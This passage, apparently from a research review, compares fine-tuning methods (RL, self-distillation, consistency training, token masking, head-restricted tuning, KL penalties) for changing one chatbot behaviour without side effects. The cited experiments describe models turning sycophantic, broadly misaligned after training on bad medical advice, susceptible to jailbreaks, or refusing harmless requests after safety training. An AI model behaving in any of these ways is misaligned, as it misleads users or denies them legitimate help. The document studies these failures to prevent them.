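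Lai and colleagues also trained without GRPO's KL penalty. Average accuracy on the seven tasks was 59.5% without the penalty and 60.0% with it, which suggests that the penalty was not the main protection against side effects. But training became unstable without it, and the model did worse on a test of whether it reports objects that aren't in a picture. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored 74.2% on that test, compared with 88.5% when trained with the penalty.

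### How a harmless reward can change the persona

*RL's Razor* measured skills, but a model can keep its skills while its persona changes, as did most of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm.

Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning on harmless stylistic rewards produced broad misalignment. *RL's Razor* found that on-policy training changes a model less than SFT does for the same gain on a task. These findings are compatible because a smaller change can still be harmful.

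This could happen in the compliment example. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of the chatbot's answers are friendly and 10% are curt, and that the friendly ones open with a compliment much more often.

| Type of answer | With compliment | Without compliment |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.585 | 0.315 |
| Curt | 0.015 | 0.085 |

If training rewards answers without a compliment, the smallest possible change removes the middle column and rescales the last one. Curt answers then make up 21% of the total (0.085/0.40). Their share has doubled, even though the reward did not depend on tone and the model wrote every training answer itself.

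Keeping curt answers at 10% would take a divergence of 0.96 nats from the reference model instead of 0.92. As in the two-input example, the more selective solution requires a slightly larger change. A preference for the smallest change therefore preserves links between behaviours, including those the developer would like to break.

A harmful change can also be limited to prompts outside the training set, where nobody measured the divergence. OpenAI's goblin metaphors are a mild real example, in which a reward for style affected the model's writing outside the setting it was intended for.

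The example suggests a quick check that a developer can run before training. The developer samples a few thousand answers from the reference model, splits them by whether they would earn the reward, and has a judge model score both groups for warmth, honesty and other traits. If the groups differ on a trait, the reward will probably shift that trait too. The check would miss any trait that the judge model isn't asked to score.

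### Fewer changed tokens

Token-by-token comparisons show that reinforcement learning can change a model much more narrowly than SFT does. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning problems with SFT or GRPO. For each token in a trained model's answers, they checked how the original model ranked it at that position.

| Original model's rank for the chosen token | After SFT | After GRPO |
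|---|---|---|
| First | 78.9% | 95.1% |
| Second or third | 15.6% | 4.8% |
| Fourth or lower | 5.5% | 0.2% |

In a 200-token answer, about 11 tokens would come from the bottom row after SFT, compared with fewer than one after GRPO. Many of the words that shifted after SFT, such as "requested" and "allowed", are used to describe or present a problem, which suggests that the models had partly learned the style of the training data.

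SFT ran for about 1,500 steps at five times GRPO's learning rate, while GRPO ran for 190 steps with a weak KL penalty. GRPO changed fewer tokens, but not simply because it had learned less. In the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, accuracy on the target problems rose from 41.2% to 52.2% with GRPO and to 44.5% with SFT. On one programming benchmark, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 44.0% with GRPO and fell to 34.2% with SFT.

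*Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar contrast using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. After one form of reinforcement learning, the next-token probabilities of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model were almost unchanged at over 98% of positions. After DAPO, a variant that allows larger updates and has no KL penalty, they were almost unchanged at over 83%. SFT produced larger and more widespread changes. The changes from reinforcement learning were concentrated near the start of answers and, to a lesser extent, near the end. An opening compliment is therefore in the part that such training tends to change most.

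Changing a small share of tokens can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In the same study, the original model wrote answers to competition mathematics problems, but about 7.6% of the tokens came from the more conservatively trained model. Only about half of these differed from the token the original model would have used. Accuracy rose from 8.2% to over 25%, roughly the trained model's own level. A few early words could presumably also change an answer's tone, so finding few changed tokens is weak evidence that the persona is intact.

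Some forms of reinforcement learning change a model more than others. *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that, on difficult mathematics problems, GRPO and a variant with self-distillation kept the model close to the original at most token positions. A third method, designed to encourage exploration, changed the model at far more positions.

### When the wanted answer is rare

On-policy training can only reinforce what the model produces, so it may barely increase a behaviour that the model seldom shows. If one answer in 1,000 has the wanted behaviour and GRPO samples a group of eight answers per prompt, fewer than 1% of groups will contain it. Removing compliments is much easier, because if the chatbot has a 60% chance of giving a compliment on every prompt, about 98% of groups will include answers both with and without one.

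In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a document in the prompt even when it contradicted what the model had memorised. GRPO hardly changed this behaviour. The original model followed the document in 55.8% of the cases where it gave either the document's answer or the memorised one. Five versions of GRPO raised this by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, SFT on conflicting documents by 6.2 points, and DPO by 8.7.

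Four of the five GRPO versions did not reward this behaviour directly, which might explain their small gains, but the version that did gained only 0.8 points. GRPO still added just 0.1 points after some supervised training had made the wanted answer more common, so rarity does not fully explain the small gains either. The methods also differed in data and amount of training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the objective.

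### Self-distillation

Supervised training can also use the model's own answers. In self-distillation, the model produces its own training examples, usually with a filter or a better prompt. The developer could sample answers from the chatbot and discard those that open with a compliment, which would require about 2.5 samples for each one kept. The remaining answers follow the rescaled distribution from the first table, so the target of SFT on them is the smallest change that removes the opening compliments. The same approach can supply refusals to mix into other training data.

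This lets the developer inspect the training data before any weights change. If 21% of the remaining answers are curt, the developer can discard some of them until the share is back to 10%. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer can't make this kind of correction without adding tone to the reward.

Alternatively, the developer can have the chatbot answer with an instruction such as "don't open with praise", then train it to give the same answers without the instruction. Cho and colleagues trained their SFT models this way, and one Qwen model lost more friendliness in everyday conversations than it did when given the longer prompt. Self-distillation can therefore train a model to keep a prompt's side effects after the prompt is removed.

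### Consistency training

A chatbot may answer a question correctly but change its answer if the user suggests a wrong one. Consistency training uses the good answer to correct the bad one. In Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, the model first answers a clean prompt. The researchers then add a biasing cue, such as "I like answer A", and train the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt. The loss is

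L = −ln new(y | prompt with cue), with y drawn from old(· | clean prompt).

This is ordinary SFT on the model's own answers, and the pair of prompts specifies what should stay the same. A second version instead trains the model to reduce the squared distance between its activations on the two prompts, over the final tokens the prompts share.

Irpan and colleagues compared these methods with DPO and with SFT on answers from older models. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with separate training runs for sycophancy and jailbreaks. The sycophancy test measures how often the model avoids a wrong answer suggested by the user, and MMLU measures its knowledge without such suggestions. The last column covers harmless requests that look harmful.

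| Method | Avoids suggested answer | MMLU accuracy | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Consistency of answers | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistency of activations | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| SFT on older models' answers | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |

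In the sycophancy experiments, training on the model's own answers worked better than training on another model's. SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, lowered MMLU accuracy by 24 points and made sycophancy worse. Consistency training on the model's own answers lowered accuracy by about one point and reduced sycophancy slightly. Sycophancy fell more in Gemma 3 27B, which avoided the suggested answer 79.5% of the time after consistency training, up from 67.8%, with no loss on MMLU.

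The jailbreak results are less clear. Consistency training on answers stopped nearly all the attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. SFT on answers from the previous Gemini model stopped fewer attacks but led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues chose each model's settings by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some milder settings caused less refusal. The test of harmless requests contained only 105 prompts, so the 95% interval for the share answered after consistency training on answers is wide, from 64% to 82%.

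Training on the model's own answers did not make DPO selective. The model wrote both the preferred answers, from clean prompts, and the rejected ones, from altered prompts. Yet DPO made Gemini more sycophantic in one experiment and led to the most refusals of harmless requests in the other.

Consistency training only works if the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Otherwise it spreads the bad behaviour, so Irpan and colleagues filtered out unsafe answers to the clean prompts in their jailbreak data. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites later work by Gautam and colleagues, who used consistency training to reduce persona drift, and by Africa and Mani, who showed that it can worsen misalignment a model already has.

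This method would suit a developer whose chatbot flatters only users who mention their credentials, because the developer can get a good answer by asking the same question without the credentials. If the chatbot compliments everyone, the developer would have to add an instruction to the prompt to get a good answer, as in self-distillation.

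## Can training be confined to the parts of an answer that carry the behaviour?

Most of the text in an answer has nothing to do with compliments, even when the chatbot wrote the answer itself, but SFT trains on every token. The developer could instead count only some tokens in the loss, compare answers that differ only in the compliment, or update only part of the network. Each of these methods has reduced side effects in some experiments, but few of those experiments checked whether the model had learned the target behaviour equally well.

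### Loss masking

Loss masking gives each token of an example answer a weight wₜ of 1 or 0. The loss becomes

L = −Σₜ wₜ ln new(token t | prompt and earlier tokens) / Σₜ wₜ.

A token with weight 0 stays in the text as context for later tokens but adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't reward the model for producing it.

Suppose each of the copywriter's answers has a ten-token opening followed by 200 more tokens. If the loss counts only the opening, it no longer rewards the copywriter's vocabulary and formatting in the rest of the answer. In the first section's illustration, small shifts in those 200 tokens made up 4 of the 4.7 nats of divergence. However, masking the later tokens doesn't stop them from changing, because the same weights produce both parts of the answer. Each opening token also counts 21 times as much as before, since the formula divides by the number of counted tokens.

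Masking can also keep an unwanted behaviour out of training. If a developer wants to teach legal knowledge from answers that open with compliments, masking the compliments avoids training the model to flatter more. It would not make compliments rarer, because masking a compliment does not directly lower its probability.

### Masking surprising tokens

Some tokens affect training far more than others. SFT raises the score of each next token in an example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.05 therefore gets a push 19 times as large as one with a probability of 0.95. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) concludes that the tokens a model predicts with the least confidence tend to dominate the update.

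In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) suggest that this may explain part of the benefit of training on a model's own answers. They measured surprise as perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. On a set of Python problems, the average perplexity for Llama 3 8B was 4.83 on the solutions supplied with the dataset and 1.16 on the model's own. They then trained on the supplied solutions but masked every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.40). Ordinary fine-tuning cut Llama's scores on other tasks by an average of 34.7%, compared with 0.2% for training with the mask.

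To check whether the choice of tokens mattered, they masked different quarters of the tokens when training the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2.

| Tokens masked | Change on other tasks | Change on the Python task |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −25.2% |
| A random quarter | −8.6% | −15.6% |
| The least surprising quarter | −7.9% | −18.7% |
| The most surprising quarter | +0.4% | 0.0% |

Masking the most surprising tokens worked best, but the model gained nothing on the target task. Ordinary fine-tuning was a poor baseline because it made the model worse at that task. Llama did improve by 3.2% on the Python task with the mask, but its weights moved only 0.55 units, compared with 17.75 without the mask. A run restrained so strongly that its weights did not measurably move also scored 2.2% higher, so much of Llama's gain could be noise. The small update does not fully explain the results, though,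 because runs that used other methods to keep the weight change about as small lost 3.5% to 11.2% on other tasks.

A mask based on surprise would not suit the developer removing compliments, because it would remove the openings that the training is meant to teach. In the earlier example, the chatbot's most common opening without a compliment had a probability of 0.30, or a perplexity of 3.3.

### Finding the tokens behind emergent misalignment

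A more direct approach is to measure which tokens a side effect depends on. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME* (Token Attribution and Masking for Emergent misalignment), did this for models trained on bad medical advice. They began with a Llama 3.1 8B model that other researchers had already made misaligned with such advice. Its LoRA update is separate from the original weights, so one can apply any fraction λ of it:

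weights(λ) = original weights + λ × update.

The attribution score of a token is the rise in its log-probability when the full update is applied:

score(i) = ln p₁(token i) − ln p₀(token i),

where p₁ is the probability at λ = 1 and p₀ the probability at λ = 0. With invented figures, a rise from 0.02 to 0.20 for "completely" gives a score of 2.3, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 for "insulin" gives 0.1. Masud and Parvez also measured the effect of the first quarter of the update, and the two scores ranked tokens similarly (a rank correlation of 0.81).

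Among 409,330 scored tokens from 6,849 answers, the top 5% held 32% of the total positive score, and the top 10% held half. A similar model from the Qwen family gave almost the same figures.

In Llama, many of the highest-scoring tokens were words that make advice sound more certain than it should, such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe" and "unnecessary". Few were medical terms. Words on the researchers' list of overconfident terms made up 5.3% of all tokens but accounted for 12.9% of the score within the top 1%, while medical terms made up 2.9% of all tokens and accounted for 0.44% of that score.

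Tokens that had a low probability under the original model have more room to rise, so Masud and Parvez divided the tokens into five groups with similar starting probabilities and repeated the analysis within each group. In Llama, the overconfident words were still over-represented among the top tokens, typically by a factor of 1.9. In Qwen, the factor was only 1.1, and it fell below 1 after a further correction for differences between whole answers. The link with overconfidence is therefore well supported in only one of the two model families.

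The causal test used smaller models, starting from the ordinary chat versions without the earlier update. They were trained on the same medical answers, with the same text in every condition. One condition masked the 40% of tokens with the highest scores, and another masked a random 40%. Each model then answered eight non-medical questions 100 times.

| Training | Llama 1B: misaligned answers | Llama 1B: coherence | Qwen 1.5B: misaligned answers | Qwen 1.5B: coherence |
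|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 87.9 | 0.0% | 89.4 |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 73.8 | 4.5% | 71.3 |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 75.2 | 6.4% | 71.9 |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 87.4 | 0.1% | 91.6 |

The effect is large in both families, and removing the same number of tokens at random did not reproduce it. But each row comes from one training run on one kind of data, and the models are small. With only eight questions, the 95% interval for the 8.6% figure runs from 3.0% to 14.9%.

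### Did the masked model learn the task?

The task in this experiment was to imitate bad medical advice. On 200 answers kept out of training, the Llama model trained with the top 40% of tokens masked had a perplexity of 12.5, compared with 6.3 for the model trained on all tokens. This means the typical probability it gave to a token in those answers was about half as high.

Masud and Parvez argue that the model had still learned the medical content. Compared with random masking, masking the top tokens multiplied perplexity by 3.7 on overconfident words but by only 1.3 on medical terms. But the word categories are too coarse to show whether it had. The medical list contains only 50 common terms, so much of the actual advice must fall into the "other" category, where perplexity doubled. The list of overconfident words includes "not", "safe" and "avoid", which often express the false claim,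 as "safe" does in advice that it is safe to skip a dose.

The perplexity comparison also lacks a figure for the model before training. If the original model's perplexity on medical terms was already close to the masked model's 5.4, the masked model had learned little about them. A direct test would be to ask the masked model new medical questions and count the wrong answers. Without such a test, its near-normal alignment and coherence could mean either that training was selective or that it hardly changed the model.

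The random mask does not rule out the second explanation. It removed as many tokens as the targeted mask but much less of the loss, because attribution scores and surprise were strongly correlated (0.68). Masud and Parvez acknowledge this and suggest comparing against random tokens that are as surprising as the targeted ones. They deliberately chose a strong mask (40%), and a smaller one might do less harm.

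The attribution score shows what training changed, whether or not the developer wanted the change. In the compliment example, the direct openings would probably be among the highest-scoring tokens, so the developer would have to exempt them and mask only high-scoring tokens later in the answer. The method also requires a first fine-tuned model, so it takes at least two training runs.

### Masking risky spans before training

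Harmless-looking instruction data can weaken a model's refusals, so it would be useful to find the responsible passages before training. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) ranks every token in a dataset by risk and masks the riskiest share. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead masks longer spans, such as phrases and sentences, so that the same masks work for models with different tokenizers.

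*DataShield* first runs three chat models on harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer and an unsafe one. For each model, it finds 16 main directions in the activations for the safe answers and 16 for the unsafe ones. The alignment of an activation h with a set of directions U is the share of its squared length that lies within them:

φ(h, U) = |U Uᵀ h|² / |h|².

The risk at a token is its alignment with the unsafe directions minus its alignment with the safe ones. Activations also carry information from earlier tokens, so a word like "bomb" can make the harmless words after it look risky. To correct for this, the method uses half the change in risk from one token to the next. If the risk jumps from 0.10 to 0.70 at "bomb" and is 0.65 at the next word, the two values are 0.30 and −0.025, so only "bomb" stands out. The method scores each span by its largest value, averaged over the three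 models, and leaves the top 20% of spans out of the loss.

The researchers applied the masks to four models they had not used in the scoring. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that succeeded after the models were trained on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions.

| Model | No mask | Random mask | Earlier token-level mask | *DataShield* mask | *DataShield*, whole examples removed |
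|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 medium | 76.0 | 68.7 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.0 | 42.8 | 46.1 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 23.1 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.1 | 35.2 | 40.8 | 12.6 | 11.5 |

The masks lowered scores on a general test of instruction following by about one percentage point. But masking spans was hardly better than the simpler option of dropping the riskiest 20% of examples. Across two datasets and two safety benchmarks, attack success averaged 14.9% with masks and 15.1% with whole examples removed, and removal preserved slightly more general ability. In this study, most of the benefit came from identifying risky data rather than from locating the risky spans within each example.

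*DataShield*'s lead over the earlier token-level method also depends on whether that method can use the target model. After training on a second dataset, Dolly, *DataShield*'s masks led by 25 to 31 points on HarmBench when neither method could use the target model. The lead was 2 to 14 points when the token-level method used the target model to compute its masks, as a developer with only one model to train would do.

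Neither safety benchmark measures changes in persona. To protect the chatbot's warmth, the developer could use warm and curt answers in place of the safe and unsafe ones, then look for curt spans in the copywriter's text, although nobody has tested this version.

### Pairs that differ only in the target trait

Preference pairs can confine training to the relevant parts of an answer without a mask. This doesn't work if one writer supplies all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, because DPO then also teaches the model the difference in their styles.

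Baines and colleagues encountered this problem when training the personality adapters in *Persona Cartography*. In the procedure they adapted, a second "teacher" model wrote the preferred answers in character, and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. When the teacher wrote both, traits became less entangled, and the adapters for raising and lowering a trait moved it in opposite directions more reliably.

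If the teacher writes only the preferred answers, training to raise a trait and training to lower it can move the weights in broadly similar directions. Let T be the change in the weights that strengthens the trait, and S the change that makes the model write more like the teacher. Training to raise the trait pushes towards T + S, and training to lower it pushes towards −T + S. If T has length 1, S has length 2 and they are at right angles, the cosine between the two updates is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. If the teacher also writes the rejected answers, S cancels and the cosine is −1.

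The adapters' weights are consistent with this account. Along the main directions in which the adapters differed, those that raised a trait lay on the opposite side of the original model from those that lowered it, but only when the teacher had written both answers. Baines and colleagues report the advantage as a practical finding and don't give a measured comparison of side effects. Having the teacher write both answers also can't remove differences that accompany the trait in the teacher's own writing. If its agreeable answers are also more cautious, training on the pairs will make the model more cautious too. The procedure ended with SFT, which has no rejected answer to cancel the teacher's style, and the finished adapters still had the side effects described earlier.

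The developer removing compliments could have the chatbot write both answers, or copy one answer and delete the compliment from the copy. Deletion gives the closest match, but the preferred answer is then always shorter, so the model might learn to be brief. Replacing the compliment with a neutral sentence of the same length would avoid this. When the two answers are very similar, DPO can also make both less probable, a risk Razin and colleagues identified, so the developer would need to track the probability of the preferred answers during training.

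### Training selected attention heads

The other way to localise training is to freeze most of the network. An early example is pinpoint tuning, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*. They wanted to stop chat models from abandoning correct answers when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

The researchers looked for the responsible attention heads, the components within each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They replaced each head's output with the one it gave when the user agreed instead, and measured how much less the model favoured an apology. About 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. Disabling them one after another reduced the rate of apologies in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 from 100% to 18%. They then used SFT to train only the 64 most influential heads, on examples in which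 the assistant defends correct answers and corrects wrong ones.

| What training changed | Stands by its answer (%) | Keeps a correct answer (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 |
| All weights | 61.6 | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 |
| 64 selected heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads | 60.1 | 74.1 | Not given | Not given |
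| LoRA | 70.0 | 79.7 | 66.0 | 37.9 |
| LoRA on the selected heads | 86.3 | 86.2 | 66.7 | 36.9 |

Training the selected heads was clearly more selective than training all the weights. It changed the target behaviour more, preserved mathematics and reasoning, and produced a KL divergence of 0.0026 on ordinary web text, compared with 0.0476 when all the weights were trained. A weaker effect on the target behaviour therefore can't explain its smaller side effects.

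The choice of heads in pinpoint tuning matters less than the method's name suggests. Tuning random heads produced more than 80% of the improvement on both sycophancy measures, though results varied more between runs. It also left accuracy before the user's challenge slightly higher, at 49.5% compared with 47.0%. LoRA without head selection preserved general ability about as well as pinpoint tuning. Much of the protection may therefore come from restricting the update, regardless of where it is restricted.

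Later work still uses this approach. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) selects individual neurons that predict sycophancy and updates only those. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used pinpoint tuning as a baseline for a reinforcement-learning method. With their method, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%. They found the method comparable to pinpoint tuning and SFT on synthetic data.

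Pinpoint tuning also had less effect than a developer might want on other tests, which measure how often a model's opinions match the user's. Agreement fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%. Full SFT did little better, at 80.7%, so the limit probably came more from the training data than from the choice of heads.

### Training only the last layers

Some behaviours seem to depend mainly on particular layers. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer in the wrong language. They converted the activations at each layer of Qwen3 32B into words and found that the words were mostly English until about layer 55, even when the prompt was in another language. They therefore trained only the last two layers, on business questions in five languages.

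The researchers tested the model on other subjects, with instructions in English and questions in the target language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 8% to 99.6%, close to the 99.9% reached by training the whole model. Training randomly chosen layers raised the share to 98.3%, but accuracy on the questions fell to 1.7%. Unlike in pinpoint tuning, the choice of which parts to train mattered a great deal.

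This is good evidence that a small part of the network can learn the target behaviour, but weak evidence that training only that part reduces side effects. Training the last two layers raised accuracy from 60.5% to 74.4%, and training the whole model raised it to 78.8%, so full training did no visible damage that the restriction could have prevented. Tamo and colleagues also report that the middle layers represented prompts as before, but freezing those layers guarantees this, since nothing that feeds into them has changed. They did not measure tone, refusals or other aspects of the persona.

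The best layers to train also depend on the behaviour. In the experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, training late layers reduced the spread of unsafe medical advice but made almost no difference to the spread of sycophancy.

### Do few weights mean few behaviours?

Freezing most of the network may not confine training to one behaviour, because a handful of attention heads can serve several. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied four cues that lead models to abandon correct answers in multiple-choice tests, including a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. In three models, resetting the same eight heads to their output without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers across all four cues. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Training those eight heads to resist one cue would probably also change how the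 model responds to the others, though that might be welcome in this case.

The heads that carry a behaviour may also not be the ones that training changed. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's weights for these heads into chat models, the chat models still abandoned correct answers about as often. In two other models, they studied the final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made suggested answers more influential. Exchanging the attention patterns in six layers just below some of the key heads moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level of influence. Locating a behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily show where to train.

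Very small updates can have broad effects. In *An Emergent Mirage*, training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on risky financial advice made a 14-billion-weight Qwen model misaligned on unrelated questions. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, such an adapter contains only 10,240 numbers.

Freezing weights can rule out the selective solution. In the earlier example with two inputs, the selective update used the second weight to cancel the side effect of changing the first. If the developer freezes the second weight, no objective can fully achieve the target without the side effect. Freezing helps when the remaining weights affect the target much more than they affect other behaviour, which the developer can check only by measuring both effects.

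## Can a penalty or extra data protect the rest of the model's behaviour?

Anchoring specifies which behaviour the model should keep, whereas masking and freezing only limit what training acts on. To anchor a model, the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model, or extra examples of the behaviour worth keeping. In several experiments this prevented most of the measured side effects. How well it works depends on which prompts the developer protects and on who wrote the answers in the extra examples.

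### A penalty on the training prompts

The simplest form of KL-regularised SFT computes the penalty on the answers already in the training set:

L = L_SFT + λ × KL(old, new), summed over the tokens of the training answers.

With LoRA this needs no second copy of the model, because switching off the added matrices restores the original.

This penalty resists the wanted change along with the side effects. At any one position, the loss is lowest when

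new = (data + λ × old) / (1 + λ),

where "data" is the distribution of next tokens in the examples. The copywriter's answers never open with a compliment and the chatbot's do so 60% of the time, so the best compromise is a compliment in 0.6λ/(1 + λ) of answers. That is 5.5% if λ is 0.1, and 30% if λ is 1. The other direction of the divergence, KL(new, old), has a different optimum but also leaves some compliments in place.

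### A penalty on separate prompts

The developer can instead compute the penalty on prompts where behaviour should not change:

L = L_SFT on the training data + λ × KL(old, new) on the protective prompts.

In the earlier example with two inputs, a penalty on the unrelated output makes the selective update, (1, −0.75), the best solution for any positive λ, because it fits the target exactly and incurs no penalty.

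*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses this kind of penalty while training Qwen3-8B in a harmless skill, predicting how its answers would change if the prompt were different. The researchers computed the penalty on unrelated conversations from a public collection, and the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts stayed essentially the same. This was a fairly easy case, because the new skill applied only to a special kind of follow-up question.

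The strength of the penalty still matters. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model that had already learned mathematics on chat, with a penalty on 512 stored mathematics prompts and none on the chat data. A badly chosen penalty strength (λ) either kept the model from learning chat or made it forget more mathematics.

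If the protective prompts are everyday questions, the penalty would also preserve the compliments the developer is trying to remove, because the reference model opens 60% of its answers to such questions with one. The developer would have to start the penalty after the opening or choose prompts that rarely draw compliments.

### Activations, gradients and added data

A penalty can also act on the model's internal activations, h, at chosen layers:

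L = L_SFT + λ × |h_new − h_old|².

This is stricter than a KL penalty, because it also resists internal changes that would not affect the answer.

Gradient projection changes the training step instead of the loss. If g is the gradient for the task and a the gradient for the protective data, the algorithm removes the part of g that lies along a:

g′ = g − (g · a / |a|²) × a.

In the two-input example, g is (1, 0) and a is (0.6, 0.8), so g′ is (0.64, −0.48), a multiple of the selective update (1, −0.75). With hundreds of protective examples, a is their average gradient, so a step can leave their average loss unchanged while helping some and harming others. The guarantee also holds only for small steps. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* lists projection among the defences that curvature can defeat later in training.

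The last option is to mix protective examples into the training set, perhaps with a larger weight w:

L = L_SFT on the training data + w × L_SFT on the protective data.

If the reference model wrote the protective answers, this is a KL penalty in another form. The average loss on answers drawn from the old model is

−E[ ln new(y) ] = KL(old, new) + a constant,

so both have the same gradient on average. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) relies on this, adding one answer from the initial model for every four samples of task data. If someone else wrote the answers, the loss is lowest when the model imitates that writer, and the protective data can cause side effects of their own.

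### Three hundred protective examples

Azarbal and colleagues tested whether a small protective dataset could achieve the three goals of selective generalisation. They kept this dataset to less than a quarter of the training data and left gaps in its coverage, because developers cannot foresee every context where a side effect might appear.

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. A perfectly selective method would produce a model that gives bad medical advice but good answers about everything else. The protective data consisted of about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers.

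Mixing these examples into the training data did not help, and general alignment fell slightly. Giving them more weight improved general alignment but weakened the target behaviour. The two best trade-off curves came from a KL penalty on the same examples and from DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Longer training with the KL penalty improved its trade-off further. Safe LoRA, which projects the weight update onto directions associated with earlier safety training, did worse than the other methods.

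The gap between mixing and the KL penalty is surprising because their formulas are closely related. A likely reason, which one of the researchers gave in a reply to a reader, is that the protective answers did not come from the model, and some were good only compared with the rejected answers they had originally been paired with. Mixing trained the model to copy these answers, whereas the KL penalty used them only as text for comparing the two models. A more varied set of safety examples worked better when mixed in.

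The second experiment is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, because every training answer was correct. A small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In the training data, some users asked for the answer, and others proposed one and asked whether it was right. The proposed answers were always right, so the model always agreed with them in the training examples. Training improved its arithmetic, including on remainders, which did not appear in the data. But the model also confirmed more wrong answers about mathematics and, to a lesser extent, about capital cities and medicine.

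The protective data were corrections of false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of skill and honesty, and the KL and activation penalties were also promising. The ranking is uncertain because the 95% intervals over six training runs were wide. The subject of the protective data also mattered, since only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about them.

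### How far protection spreads

Azarbal and colleagues studied this dependence in a toy task. They taught a Gemma model to name a colour when given the position of a point and a trigger word. The words came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. Once the model answered perfectly, they changed the colours for positive emotions only. The model learned the new colours, and its accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero.

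They then repeated the training with protective examples from one other category at a time. A single word, such as one food, usually preserved the right answers for that word and little else, but a single random string restored much of the accuracy on other random strings. Five words from a category helped preserve accuracy on the rest of that category and often began to help other categories too. Accuracy on negative emotions, however, recovered slowly, and protecting them rarely helped any other category.

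The researchers attribute this pattern to distance in meaning. "Sad" is closer to "happy" than a random string is, so the model needs more examples to learn that the new rule does not apply to "sad". Random strings were also the only category with its own colour rule from the start, so the model may already have treated them separately, regardless of their meaning.

If real behaviours work the same way, those most similar to the target need the most protective data. For the chatbot, these behaviours might be encouragement later in an answer and sympathy for an unhappy user. Refusals of dangerous requests may need fewer examples, but they would still need some.

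### Comparing defences on bad advice

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that a company could use if it lets customers fine-tune its models. A good defence would prevent broad misalignment, let the model learn the customer's task even if that task is narrowly harmful, and keep the model's answers coherent.

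Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice, using 5,400 examples each time. A judge model scored its answers to general questions and to new questions on the training subject. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The defences included a KL penalty and an activation penalty, both on the training answers. Preventive steering and inoculation prompting, which supply the unwanted trait during training, used an "evil" persona vector and an "evil" system prompt. The remaining defences mixed in about 270 answers to harmless requests from a broad public dataset. The researchers picked these examples at random, had the original model write new answers to the prompts, or selected the examples by the score

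s = (L_bad − L_good) / (L_good + ε).

L_good is the original model's average loss per token on the answer, L_bad is the average for several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. If the two losses are 0.5 and 0.8, the score is about 0.6. A high score means that the answer is much less likely under the misaligned models than under the original model. None of these models had trained on the subject under test. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

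The table shows the results for medical advice, as percentages of answers.

| Training | General: misaligned | General: incoherent | Medical: misaligned | Medical: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Plain SFT | 19.75 | 11.21 | 51.73 | 32.07 |
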